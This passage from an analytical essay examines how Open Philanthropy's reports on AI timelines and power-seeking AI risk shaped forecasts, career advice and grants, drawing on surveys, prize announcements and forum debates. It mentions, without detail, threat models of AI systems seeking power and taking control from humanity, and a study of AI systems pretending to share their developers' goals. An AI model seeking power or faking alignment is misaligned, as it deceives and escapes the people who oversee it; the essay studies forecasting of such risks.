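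Yudkowsky and Thorstad agree that a well-funded institution can give a weak argument undeserved authority, but they disagree about which way the reports are wrong. Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's date was too late and Carlsmith's risk estimate too low. Thorstad doubts that the danger is as great as the reports suggest, and most of his academic readers are even more doubtful than he is. Thorstad also uses Yudkowsky as his example of a person who gets too much deference, describing Yudkowsky's record as one of "bombastic and inaccurate predictions".

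Both could be right about the process. A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 is a moderate view among people who work on AI risk and an alarming one in most university departments. A foundation that stands between the two groups might choose that figure because it seems moderate to the first or alarming to the second. So even if we knew the process was biased, we wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the number.

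A person can also reject the number without objecting to the process. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reviewer calls the report "clear, extensive, and well-reasoned" but its 5% estimate "much too low".

### How one estimate comes to look like many

In October 2022, Sam Clarke's *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* described how an estimate can gain authority without anyone intending it. Clarke suspected that few people who reported an AI timeline had worked one out themselves, and that they rarely said whose view they had adopted. He worried that everyone was treating everyone else's date as independent evidence when all the dates came from about ten people. This would make them too confident and lead groups of friends to converge on a date for no good reason.

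One person who replied to Clarke had seen this happen. In about 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon reach a certain milestone, and said they had heard it from smart people they trusted. He asked a couple of those smart people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen or more people were largely repeating one opinion. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the people who trusted him had much less evidence than they thought.

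An example shows how sensible deference can have this effect. Suppose a reader's own guess about the date is typically off by 20 years, a careful researcher's is typically off by 10, and the two errors are unrelated. The reader should weight each date by one over the square of its error, which gives 80% of the weight to the researcher's date and 20% to her own. Her typical error then falls to about nine years, so she is right to defer.

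Now suppose that ten readers, with unrelated guesses of their own, all do this with the same researcher. Most of the error left in each answer comes from the researcher, so any two answers have a correlation of 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If *n* equally uncertain estimates have a correlation of *r* with one another, they carry as much information as this many independent ones:

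n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For the ten readers, this is:

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 10 / 8.2 ≈ 1.2

Someone who asks all ten people learns little more than someone who asks one. Even a hundred answers would give no more information than 1.25 independent ones. The average of the ten answers has a typical error of about eight years, but someone who took them for independent opinions would expect an error of less than three.

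The readers would have been more useful if they had kept their own guesses separate. The person asking could then have combined the ten guesses with the researcher's date and reduced the typical error to about five years. The figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation between real AI timelines, but they support Clarke's advice to say whom you are deferring to and how. In one of his sample answers, the speaker names Cotra and says that nobody else seems to have thought about the question as much.

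People can also defer without noticing. Another commenter pointed out that when someone gives you a date and technical reasons for it, you may think the reasons persuaded you even though you only trusted the speaker. The speaker may also have left out opposing arguments. A third commenter described "anti-deference", in which people become more confident that AI is coming soon because a skeptic they don't respect has denied it.

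Yudkowsky had met an effective altruist who seemed offended that he didn't move his timeline towards Open Philanthropy's. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a character called Humbali argues that anyone unsure of their own forecast should move it closer to 2050 because that forecast is more uncertain. Yudkowsky answers with a forecast that is spread over far more years and has a median 50,000 years away. It gives a 99% chance that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Doubting your own estimate therefore doesn't tell you whose to adopt. Yudkowsky didn't accuse Open Philanthropy of arguing like Humbali, and said it had mostly discussed the subject on its merits.

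### The deference survey

Clarke used the post to survey readers about whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. Anyone could respond, and 91 users of LessWrong and the effective altruism movement's forum did so in October 2022. Respondents could also name themselves if they relied on their own view of the arguments.

The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each given at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with at least roughly twice as many mentions as any remaining answer. Clarke and a colleague also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed the order slightly but left the overall pattern the same.

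Clarke and his colleague then grouped people whose views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. The Open Philanthropy group included Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report. Yudkowsky and MIRI formed a second group. Kokotajlo and respondents' own views each had a separate category, and all other answers went into a fifth. They said that other groupings were possible.

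The grouping probably understates how much people relied on Cotra's model. Kokotajlo had reached his own median by changing the inputs in her spreadsheet, so he could reasonably be counted in the Open Philanthropy group. Some respondents who named themselves may also have used her model with their own inputs, since another of Clarke's sample answers comes from a person who spent 30 minutes doing so. Of the five people respondents named most often, only Yudkowsky rejected Cotra's framework altogether.

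The survey has several limits, most of which its organizers pointed out. The respondents chose to take part and probably don't represent forum users, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on AI timelines. Ranking three names doesn't show how much weight each one gets. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much they must check a view before it counts as independent rather than deference. Two commenters suggested that some respondents may have named themselves because the community admires independent thinking.

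We also can't tell from the results how many people had adopted 2052. Cotra had moved her own date earlier by then, and someone who deferred to her might have done the same. The survey had no question about Carlsmith's estimate, and Davidson's report hadn't come out yet. Epoch weighed the sources differently when it combined several forecasts, giving less weight to Cotra than the respondents did and more to the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety.

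### Reputation or money

The survey had no question about why people deferred, but the names they gave are some evidence. Respondents named Cotra at least twice as often as Karnofsky, who had far more say over Open Philanthropy's grants and would have been the obvious choice if they had mainly wanted to please a funder. They also often named Yudkowsky, one of the foundation's harshest critics. A reputation for careful thinking explains these choices better than a wish to please a funder does.

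People closer to the movement's leaders sometimes say that reputation is deserved. In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a staff member of the research organization Forethought writes that, as an outsider, he wondered whether anyone had carefully vetted the movement's main ideas. He became more impressed with its leading thinkers as he got to know them. This is weak evidence, since he now works among the people he is praising, and a thoughtful person can still publish a bad estimate.

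Reputation and money are also hard to separate in Cotra's case. Respondents may have deferred to her because she had thought about timelines longer than almost anyone else, but she could do so because Open Philanthropy paid her to.

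## Whether the reports steered plans and grants

Clarke's survey showed that many forum users deferred to Cotra on AI timelines, but not whether any of them would have acted differently if her median had been 2035 or 2080. Writers who use one of the reports usually say what they took from it, without saying what they would have done with a different number.

### Career advice based on the power-seeking report

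The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people on how to do good with their careers, and publishes "problem profiles" of the issues it thinks they should work on. Its profile of AI risk, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), focuses on power-seeking by strategically aware planning systems with advanced capabilities, "as set out by Joe Carlsmith". Hilton therefore adopted both the threat that Carlsmith describes and the three properties that define the dangerous systems.

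Hilton guessed, based on other people's estimates, that the risk was around 10% within the next 100 years, rather than adopting Carlsmith's 5%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Hilton's covers twice as long a period and every way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He noted that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5% and others much higher than 50%, and said he was open to either being right. He also thanked Carlsmith, Cotra and more than 40 other people for reviews, comments or conversations, so the profile isn't independent support for the reports.

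In Qureshi (2025), in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, the organization announced a replacement that concentrates entirely on this threat. The new profile is 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, whose notes acknowledge that it draws "heavily" on Carlsmith's report and on his later study of AI systems that pretend to share their developers' goals. It makes five claims:

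- People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals.
- Such systems may seek power.
- They could succeed in taking it from humanity.
- People might build them without enough safeguards.
- Work on the problem is neglected and can make a difference.

The first four claims on 80,000 Hours' list cover much the same ground as Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith assigned a probability to each premise, but 80,000 Hours gives none for its claims, so a reader can't calculate an overall probability from them. Carlsmith's report doesn't discuss the fifth claim, which is essential to career advice.

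80,000 Hours' decision to recommend work on AI risk didn't depend on Carlsmith's number. It began ranking AI as the world's most pressing problem in 2016, five years before he published his report. It cites his 5% and his later figure of more than 10% alongside several other estimates. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% on average, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. 80,000 Hours then argues that even a 1% chance would be "worth taking very seriously".

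80,000 Hours' decision to rank AI first could depend on an estimate of the risk from AI. The organization says it has reviewed many possible existential threats and consistently found a catastrophe caused by AI the most likely. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord put the risk from AI at 10% and all other existential risks together at about 7%. If the risk from AI were 1% and Ord's other estimates were right, AI would still deserve attention, but a person choosing between AI and pandemics might get different advice.

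In practice, though, the ranking doesn't seem very sensitive to the size of the risk. Each additional person usually adds less as more people work on a problem, so a tenfold increase in workers could reduce the value of one more about as much as a tenfold fall in the risk. Hilton counted about 300 people working directly on catastrophic AI risk in 2022. 80,000 Hours now estimates a few thousand, using a broader definition, and still gives the problem its highest priority.

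### A prize that stated its thresholds

In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a foundation connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform its assumptions about AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, wrote that better answers would change how the fund allocated "hundreds of millions of dollars". He published his own probabilities and the changes that would significantly alter the fund's thinking:

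| Claim | Beckstead's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity loses control of AI and suffers an existential catastrophe, if artificial general intelligence is developed by 2070 | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| Artificial general intelligence arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| Artificial general intelligence arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

Anyone who persuaded the fund to move a probability to one of these thresholds would win $500,000. Beckstead defined artificial general intelligence as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that would change the world about as much.

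He used Carlsmith's report for the first row. He found its probabilities for the premises reasonable, though he thought the overall probability was perhaps somewhat low, and said he would probably change his view if persuaded that the premises were much more or less likely. His estimate therefore depended on the argument's structure, although he hadn't copied its conclusion.

The two estimates differed enough to matter to the fund. Beckstead's 15% assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence. The comparable figure for Carlsmith is the 8% that his 2021 numbers give if his timeline premise is certain, just above the 7% at which the fund would have rethought its approach. The comparison is rough because they defined the technology differently. Carlsmith had also raised his total to more than 10% by then. If he left his timeline premise at 65%, the new total implies a risk of more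 than 15%, close to Beckstead's figure.

Beckstead used Cotra's report mainly to support a view he had reached by rougher reasoning. He was very unsure how much computation artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need, so he spread his probability evenly across the orders of magnitude from the brain's computation to a few orders below evolution's. He noted that Cotra had considered the question "much more deeply" and reached a similar result. He also used Davidson's forecast, based on the history of other technologies, of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and his own sense of how quickly hardware and algorithms would improve.

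He didn't adopt Cotra's dates. Her model gave 18% by 2036 and 47% by 2050, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance by 2043, compared with his 20%. It gave 78% by 2100, compared with his 60%. If he had accepted Kokotajlo's version of the same model, with its median of about 2030, his probability for 2043 would have passed the upper threshold of 45%. So a disagreement about the inputs to Cotra's spreadsheet could have redirected a great deal of money.

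Beckstead said he cited Open Philanthropy so heavily because he thought its staff had done great work and he was familiar with it. He also wrote that others had "inadequately scrutinized" the judgments behind the fund's interest in AI, although Cotra's report had been available for two years and Carlsmith's for more than one.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 and the fund's staff resigned, so nobody found out whether a good essay would have changed how the fund spent its money. Beckstead wrote that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes. He had warned that the probabilities were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues or the fund's donors.

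Open Philanthropy (2023) then held a smaller contest for essays that could change its views on AI timelines and risk, with $225,000 for six winners. One of its two questions was again the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2043. In the December 2025 discussion, Yudkowsky complained that all the money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk, as he would have predicted. Another participant doubted that this showed much about the foundation's preferences, since it had only taken over the idea after FTX collapsed and didn't seem excited about the entries. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the judging, the prizes don't show that any of the essays changed a grant.

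### Citations and the 10% threshold

Some writers cite the reports without using their numbers. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, part of the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, lists seven examples of "threat modelling", or careful study of how a danger could arise. One is a forthcoming work by Carlsmith, probably the shorter version of his report. The institute says it is equally interested in work that argues against these risks, so it could have published the same agenda if Carlsmith's estimate had been 0.1% or 40%.

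Open Philanthropy lists all three reports in its 2024 guide to its staff's writings on AI. But when it explains why it began funding the field, it cites AI's potential to transform the world and Karnofsky's 2016 post. In that post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI arriving by 2036 at more than 10%. Without this belief, he wrote, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's focus areas, but he wouldn't have given it such high priority.

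We can use this statement to judge the biological anchors report. Karnofsky oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, and in *Forecasting Transformative AI* he called Cotra's forecast the one he found "most informative", with some caveats. If her best guess had been her conservative forecast, a 2% chance of transformative AI by 2036, he would have had a strong reason to give AI less priority. Her best guess was 18%, which supported the decision he had already made.

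| Document | Report used | What the writer took | Would another number change the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilton's 2022 profile | Power-seeking | Definition of the threat | Perhaps AI's rank among problems |
| 80,000 Hours' 2025 profile | Power-seeking | Much of the argument; 5% as one estimate among several | Not whether to work on AI if the risk is at least 1%, but perhaps its rank |
| Beckstead's 2022 prize | Power-seeking | Premises and the reasoning behind his 15% | Yes, if his estimate reached 7% or 35% |
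| Beckstead's 2022 prize | Biological anchors | Support for his own view of computing needs | Yes, if his estimate for 2043 reached 10% or 45% |
| Global Priorities Institute's agenda | Power-seeking, probably the short version | A citation | No |
| Open Philanthropy's 2024 guide | All three | Short summaries | The guide contains no plan |
| Karnofsky's 2021 summary | Biological anchors | A major input to his own probabilities | Yes, if the chance by 2036 fell well below 10% |

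The takeoff report appears only in the guide, but it may still have changed people's beliefs. In the 2025 discussion, Shah said he thought the report was more important than further work on Cotra's biological comparisons would have been, and that it had caused bigger changes of mind. He didn't name a plan or grant that changed as a result.

### What Yudkowsky says staff told him

The main evidence that the reports controlled grants is Yudkowsky's memory of private conversations. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view. He says they also told him that this sort of view would determine whether his institute, MIRI, could get funding, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money.

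Yudkowsky's account gives only one side of a funding relationship. He doesn't name the staff members or give a date, and he had strongly criticized the foundation's reasoning. But such advice would normally be given in conversation, so the lack of a written record isn't a reason to dismiss his account. If he remembers correctly, the reports mattered to at least one applicant, who had to decide whether to argue from premises he thought were false.

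He invited people to prove him wrong with evidence that people who expected AI within 30 years, or who put the risk of ruin above 10%, had controlled substantial funding before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He didn't count the fact that the foundation's staff could discuss such views, or statements that gave AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared those statements to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship announcing that his analysis suggests a 10% chance of it sinking within a week, just as the other passengers start heading for the lifeboats.

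The comparison is hard to apply to a funder. The man in the suit makes people less likely to act, whereas Open Philanthropy was paying people to work on the problem when few others were. Yudkowsky answers that we need to know what would have happened without the foundation. He suspects that its views did more harm than good once ChatGPT had made the public take AI seriously. But that claim is about its influence on public opinion, and could be true even if Cotra's date affected no grants.

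Open Philanthropy's concern for its reputation may also explain MIRI's difficulties. A participant in the 2025 discussion had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks when Open Philanthropy consulted them, and that the foundation feared for its own credibility. The same participant recalled a grant report in which the foundation said it could have given MIRI anywhere from $500,000 to $1.5 million and chose the lowest amount because of the signal it would send. The story about the academics is hearsay, but if concern about reputation reduced the grant, MIRI could have received the same amount whatever Cotra or Carlsmith concluded.

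### Why a 30-year median might not change a grant

Shah partly accepts Yudkowsky's description of Open Philanthropy's beliefs in 2020. He thinks a median of about 30 years and a risk of about 10% are reasonable figures if we have to assign some, though they leave out a lot of detail. But he disagrees with Yudkowsky about the effect of these beliefs, and thinks they made little difference to grants for technical research. Funders of such research nearly always want to act on the possibility that AI will arrive sooner or be more dangerous than they expect, he argues, because their work can have more effect in those cases.

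The reasoning is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a funder has to choose between a project that helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2036 and one that helps only if it hasn't arrived by 2050. Suppose also that the first project would do ten times as much good in its case as the second would in its own, since people will have decades to do more research if AI arrives late. We can multiply each probability by the good done, counting the second project's benefit as 1:

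| Cotra's forecast | Value of the project for AI by 2036 | Value of the project for AI after 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 | Less than 0.55 |
| Best guess | 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 | 0.53 × 1 = 0.53 |
| Conservative | 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 | More than 0.5 |

The funder should choose the first project under the aggressive forecast and the best guess, but not under the conservative forecast. A funder whose median forecast is 2052 could therefore still spend most of its money on the possibility that AI will arrive by 2036.

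The argument depends on the factor of ten, which is an assumption. Under Cotra's best guess, the project for early AI is the better choice only if it would do at least three times as much good. Shah doesn't estimate the real ratio, which probably varies from grant to grant. Training students, for example, may be more valuable if they have 20 years to become experienced researchers.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made a similar argument in the 2025 discussion. He sensed that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety targeted scenarios in which AI would arrive within 30 years and be more dangerous than a 10% risk suggests. Many staff thought they could do more about those scenarios. He thinks the foundation's AI safety work would have been massively different if it had done whatever was best assuming AI was more than 30 years away and the risk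 was below 10%.

Shlegeris separates how likely people think a scenario is from how much it influences what they do. A homeowner buys fire insurance because her house might burn down, even though she doesn't expect it to. Someone who knew only her best guess would wrongly predict that she wouldn't buy insurance. Yudkowsky may be making the same mistake if he infers the foundation's grants from its median date.

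Karnofsky says he deliberately planned for early dates. While he oversaw the work on AI risk, he spent significant time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left, to make sure it was taking the best opportunities in each case. He compares himself to a stock trader, who has to decide whether to buy and how to limit the risk but doesn't need an accurate forecast of every possible future price.

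But Karnofsky also says that people who expected AI sooner wanted the foundation to act differently. Many wanted it to spend more on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and less on policy. Some wanted it to maximize the amount of money it gave away. Karnofsky thinks both changes would often have made things worse, and says he wouldn't want more focus on maximizing giving even if AI were a year away. By his account, he rejected this advice because he disagreed with the strategy, not because he expected AI later. Someone who expected AI much sooner might have found the advice more persuasive, so his account doesn't prove that timelines had no effect.

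Shah's defense also covers only technical research. He doesn't know whether Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund campaigns to convince the public that AI was coming soon or was very dangerous, though he recalls few such projects ready for funding in 2020. A foundation whose public reports suggested a date of 2052 and a 5% risk might have hesitated to fund a campaign that gave much more alarming figures, so the reports could have affected those grants more than grants for technical research.

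### Whether researchers told the funder what it wanted to hear

Applicants might have adjusted their views to match the reports, even if staff ignored them when choosing grants. Yudkowsky thinks that researchers knew which opinions would keep their funding safe, and that the foundation also selected people who already held suitable views. He says he can't estimate how much each effect contributed.

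Shah recalls that when he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research center in Berkeley, he asked someone from Open Philanthropy what they believed about a certain question. The person declined to answer because they didn't want grantees to fit their work to the foundation's beliefs. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to adopt a view without questioning it.

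His story seems to contradict Yudkowsky's, but both could be accurate. They may have talked to different people at different times, and one employee might have kept quiet with a university research group while another was frank with MIRI. Silence also can't have protected grantees very well after the reports came out, because applicants could read what Cotra or Carlsmith believed. Shah admits that researchers may have conformed anyway.

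Yudkowsky suspects, for example, that the superforecasters sensed what kind of disagreement Open Philanthropy wanted and produced forecasts that made its own views look bold. As evidence, he said they had given AI only a 1% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Another participant checked the tournament report and found that the figure must have been at least 5%.

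The participant also pointed out that the superforecasters expected much slower progress than Open Philanthropy's staff did. If the superforecasters had wanted to please the foundation by agreeing with it, they would have forecast faster progress. Yudkowsky's theory can explain this too, since he thinks the foundation secretly wanted disagreement in one direction, but a theory that fits both agreement and disagreement is hard to test. He conceded that he should put somewhat more weight on the possibility that the superforecasters were honestly wrong.

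### What grantmakers and nearby researchers believed

Several of the foundation's grantmakers apparently held views that weren't close to those in the reports, which suggests that the reports hadn't fixed the foundation's beliefs. One participant in the 2025 discussion had thought Carlsmith's low estimate "silly" at the time, and believed that most Open Philanthropy staff working on grants motivated by AI risk had higher estimates. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. Carlsmith's original 5% was outside that range, although his revised figure was inside it.

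Luke Muehlhauser, who led the foundation's grantmaking on AI governance and policy, was even more pessimistic. He wrote that his own reasoning since 2010 had led him to believe that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all their power. He was less sure when he took other people's views into account. He added that this was his personal view and that Open Philanthropy had no single institutional view.

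We can't compare Muehlhauser's "probably" directly with Carlsmith's 5%. Muehlhauser assumes that someone builds superintelligence, which is far more capable than the minimum that concerns Carlsmith, and that the world is still poorly prepared. Carlsmith's estimate allows for the chance that none of this happens by 2070. Even so, a grantmaker with Muehlhauser's views is unlikely to have treated 5% as settled. His statement also weakens Yudkowsky's claim that there was one representative view, though staff who disagree can still follow a common rule when making grants.

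According to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, Cotra led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on technical AI safety before moving to METR. Her thinking about timelines must have influenced some of those grants, but she didn't have to follow a forecast she had published years earlier, and she had already shortened her own timeline in 2022. The report may have influenced grants more through her later judgment than through its median of 2052.

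Yudkowsky had also accused people in Oxford of sharing the foundation's late dates. The 2017 exercise at the Future of Humanity Institute suggests that many didn't. The eight medians were:

2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054, 2079

Removing any one person would leave the middle value at 2034. Six of the eight expected AI at least 17 years before Cotra's later median of 2052, and the other two expected it after 2052. Someone who knew the foundation's circle at the time recalled that many people, including close advisers to its staff, thought AI was 10 to 20 years away.

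These eight participants weren't a random sample, and 2017 was an unusual year because DeepMind's Go-playing systems had alarmed people and a couple of leading AI safety researchers had begun arguing that AI might be only five years away. Some may have moved their dates later again by 2020. The group also didn't control Open Philanthropy's money. The exercise is good evidence that early dates were respectable among researchers close to the foundation, but weak evidence that those dates determined its grants.

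### What grant records leave out

Public grant records can mislead people who try to reconstruct these decisions. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who had advised Open Philanthropy, commissioned forecasts of AI progress. A participant in the 2025 discussion searched the foundation's grants for his name and his university, found no likely match, and guessed that it hadn't paid for the forecasts. Steinhardt replied that it had, and that he thought the payment had gone directly to Hypermind, the company that produced them. The participant decided to rely less on such searches in future.

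Public statements about timelines may be incomplete too. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked with closely or treated as senior advisers. They took early dates seriously but asked the audience to keep this confidential. They feared that others would hear that AI was important and rush to build it without hearing that it was dangerous. We can't check this account because the participant felt bound not to name the speakers. If it is accurate, the foundation's published reports could have made its circle appear to expect AI later than it really did.

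It's even harder to tell why Open Philanthropy didn't make a grant. Good Ventures, which has supplied most of the money for Open Philanthropy's grants, told the foundation that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser says his team looked for other funders for such work and that the main shortage was of promising projects. The foundation made few of these grants because of the donor's preferences and the lack of good applicants, so the small number doesn't show that its staff saw no urgency. Muehlhauser also says that AI staff often disagreed about which grants were good enough and never settled such questions by majority vote, so we couldn't work out what they decided even from a complete list of their probabilities.

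Karnofsky in 2016 and Beckstead in 2022 said in advance what would change their minds, which makes their documents more useful. Both documents show that forecasts could affect very large sums, but not that any of the three reports moved money from one use to another. Together with the recollections of Shah, Shlegeris and Karnofsky, they make it more likely that the reports changed few technical grants. However, all three men had worked for the foundation or alongside people it funded, and they were defending decisions made years earlier. An internal grant assessment would be much stronger evidence than Yudkowsky's memory of a conversation. It would support him if it rejected a project because AI was probably 30 years away, and Shah if it approved one because AI might arrive by 2036.

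## What the reviewers tested and what they missed

Readers who deferred to Cotra or Carlsmith could point to expert reviews of both reports. Many of these reviews are public. The reviewers argued about how Cotra combined her anchors and how Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of his premises. Fewer of them looked closely at how fast algorithms improve, the input that turned out to cause the largest error in Cotra's forecast.

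### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers of the power-seeking report. Carlsmith posted the first batch of reviews in December 2021, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, more than seven months after he released the draft. He added one review in 2022 and another in 2023, bringing the total to 12. Two reviewers, a software engineer on an AI research team and an academic computer scientist, stayed anonymous. An economist who works on AI also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in that form.

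Open Philanthropy used a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, to ask reviewers to summarize the argument, point out anything unclear or unconvincing, and give rough probabilities. They sent their answers to a staff member, who planned to share them with Carlsmith unless a reviewer wanted to say something privately. Reviewers could also email or call Carlsmith with questions while they read. He wrote replies beside some of their comments and published both.

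The researcher Ben Garfinkel, who had already seen earlier drafts, wrote one of the published reviews. He found the report much clearer than almost anything else on the subject, but he couldn't tell what would count as humanity permanently losing power. He asked about a world imagined by the economist Robin Hanson, in which software copies of human brains run the economy. Carlsmith tended to count such copies as human, and called it an edge case if people had handed over power through voluntary trade.

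Garfinkel also pointed out that projects like the International Space Station depend on thousands of people with different skills. AI that replaced them might be a large network of systems, and the danger might come from how the systems interact rather than how developers trained each one. Carlsmith thought this point was important and agreed that his abstractions might mislead here.

Unlike a journal's referees, most of Carlsmith's reviewers signed their names, and none could block the report, because the draft was already public. His employer chose them, and nobody outside the foundation decided whether he had answered their objections. But readers can see the objections and judge for themselves, which they usually can't do with a journal's referee reports.

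Cotra's reviews are in a public folder, though Roodman's joined it only some time after he wrote it.

### Roodman's objection to combining the anchors

Cotra took a weighted average of the anchors' probability distributions. Roodman's main objection was that the anchors are all estimates of the same quantity, the computation needed to train a transformative model, so they ought to agree, and averaging does not take this into account. The standard Bayesian way to combine uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions at each point, then rescale the result so the probabilities add up to one.

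Averaging the anchors' probability distributions can give a very different result from multiplying them. Suppose one anchor's estimate of the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP and another's is 10³⁶, each with a typical error of two orders of magnitude. Averaging them with equal weights gives a wide distribution with a hump near each estimate and a typical error of 3.6 orders of magnitude around the midpoint, 10³³. Multiplying them gives a single hump at 10³³, where neither anchor's distribution has much probability, and a typical error of only 1.4 orders of magnitude.

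Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Roodman had misunderstood the anchors, which are rival hypotheses rather than measurements. A transformative model can't need both a one-second and a ten-year horizon. Averaging them would be like knowing that a friend is in either London or New York and concluding that she is in the middle of the Atlantic. The readers were right, and Roodman wasn't asking Cotra to apply the formula mechanically.

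He wanted her to look for the most plausible way to reconcile the anchors, and suggested a single model with two levels of training. One level would represent what an animal learns during its life, and the other would represent evolution or, in AI, researchers trying out different designs. That might have been a better model, but it would still have needed an estimate of how quickly algorithms improve.

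Other critics concentrated on the evolution anchor. Cotra had counted the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate their environment. Some critics thought this would add little to the total, while one who wanted to simulate the whole Earth molecule by molecule estimated that it would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Hobbhahn cut the anchor's weight to 3% because he thought evolution was very inefficient. These objections could not change the forecast much, since the anchor had a weight of only 10%. Even if evolution's route required too much computation to be feasible, Cotra's probability for 2100 would fall by at most ten percentage points.

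### Who questioned algorithmic progress

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's model was an elaborate wrapper around the single assumption that computation keeps getting cheaper at a steady rate (Moore's law). If it does, developers will eventually be able to afford any computing requirement, however absurd. Astral Codex Ten replied that every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor will hit the Earth, and that Cotra's model is still useful because it calculates a date.

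The earlier medium-horizon anchor example shows how much the forecast depends on this assumption. With Cotra's inputs, a developer can afford the median training run in 2045. If the price of computation had stayed at its 2020 level, the developer could afford only a thousandth of the computation required that year. Spending would have reached its ceiling, so only better algorithms could close the gap. Algorithmic progress would have to halve the requirement ten more times, delaying the date to about 2070.

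The delay is just as long if prices keep falling but algorithms stop improving. Nostalgebraist's argument therefore applies equally to algorithmic progress. He mentioned it almost as an aside, quoting Cotra's admission that she had done little research on it.

Hobbhahn made the criticism more directly in 2022. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, and his complaint that she used single values instead of ranges applies especially to this rate. Over 20 years, the compute requirement falls a millionfold if it halves every year, but only a hundredfold if it halves every three years. Using this whole range instead of a single value, such as two years, spreads the model's dates much more widely and gives more probability to early arrival.

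According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra had published aggressive and conservative forecasts, but her best guess gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, thinks a formal analysis with ranges for these inputs might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial.

Several people questioned this input within about two years. Cotra herself warned about it in 2020. Yudkowsky rejected the idea of a steady halving time in 2021, and Alexander assumed faster progress when he reran the model in 2022. Roodman doesn't mention the input in the summary of his review.

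A reviewer who checks each input separately can also miss a bias in how the author chose them. One commenter on Alexander's 2026 retrospective suggested that if Cotra had found faster algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date reasonable, without intending to deceive anyone. Alexander doubted this because so little research existed on algorithmic progress that she had few figures to choose from. The commenter replied that Cotra later shortened her timeline mostly by changing other parts of the model, so she had some freedom. To test this, a reviewer would need to know what date she expected before she chose the inputs.

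### Cotra's inputs and the tournament's forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provided another check on the biological anchors report. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, participants forecast alone, then discussed and revised their forecasts in teams. Nobody could yet score forecasts for distant years, so the organizers rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts.

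Some of the questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. If we use the forecasters' answers and keep her training requirements, the median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. The biggest reason is that they expected spending on training runs to grow very slowly. They forecast that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI had already spent about $50 million on training GPT-4 in 2022.

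A researcher who worked with the institute compared the two sets of inputs in early 2023. The researcher expected Cotra to be closer on the price of computation in 2025, how fast that price would fall afterwards, the cost of the largest training run by 2025, and how fast spending would then grow. The researcher expected the tournament's forecasters to be closer only on algorithmic progress.

This was weak evidence, since the forecasters had answered a question about image classifiers, and only up to 2030. But Kokotajlo, who reviewed the comparison, pointed to a newer study in which Erdil and Besiroglu found that the computation needed for the same performance was halving every nine months. The researcher chose a halving time of 1.3 to 2.3 years, compared with Cotra's two to three. With this and other choices by the researcher, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2050, only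 slightly more than Cotra's 47%.

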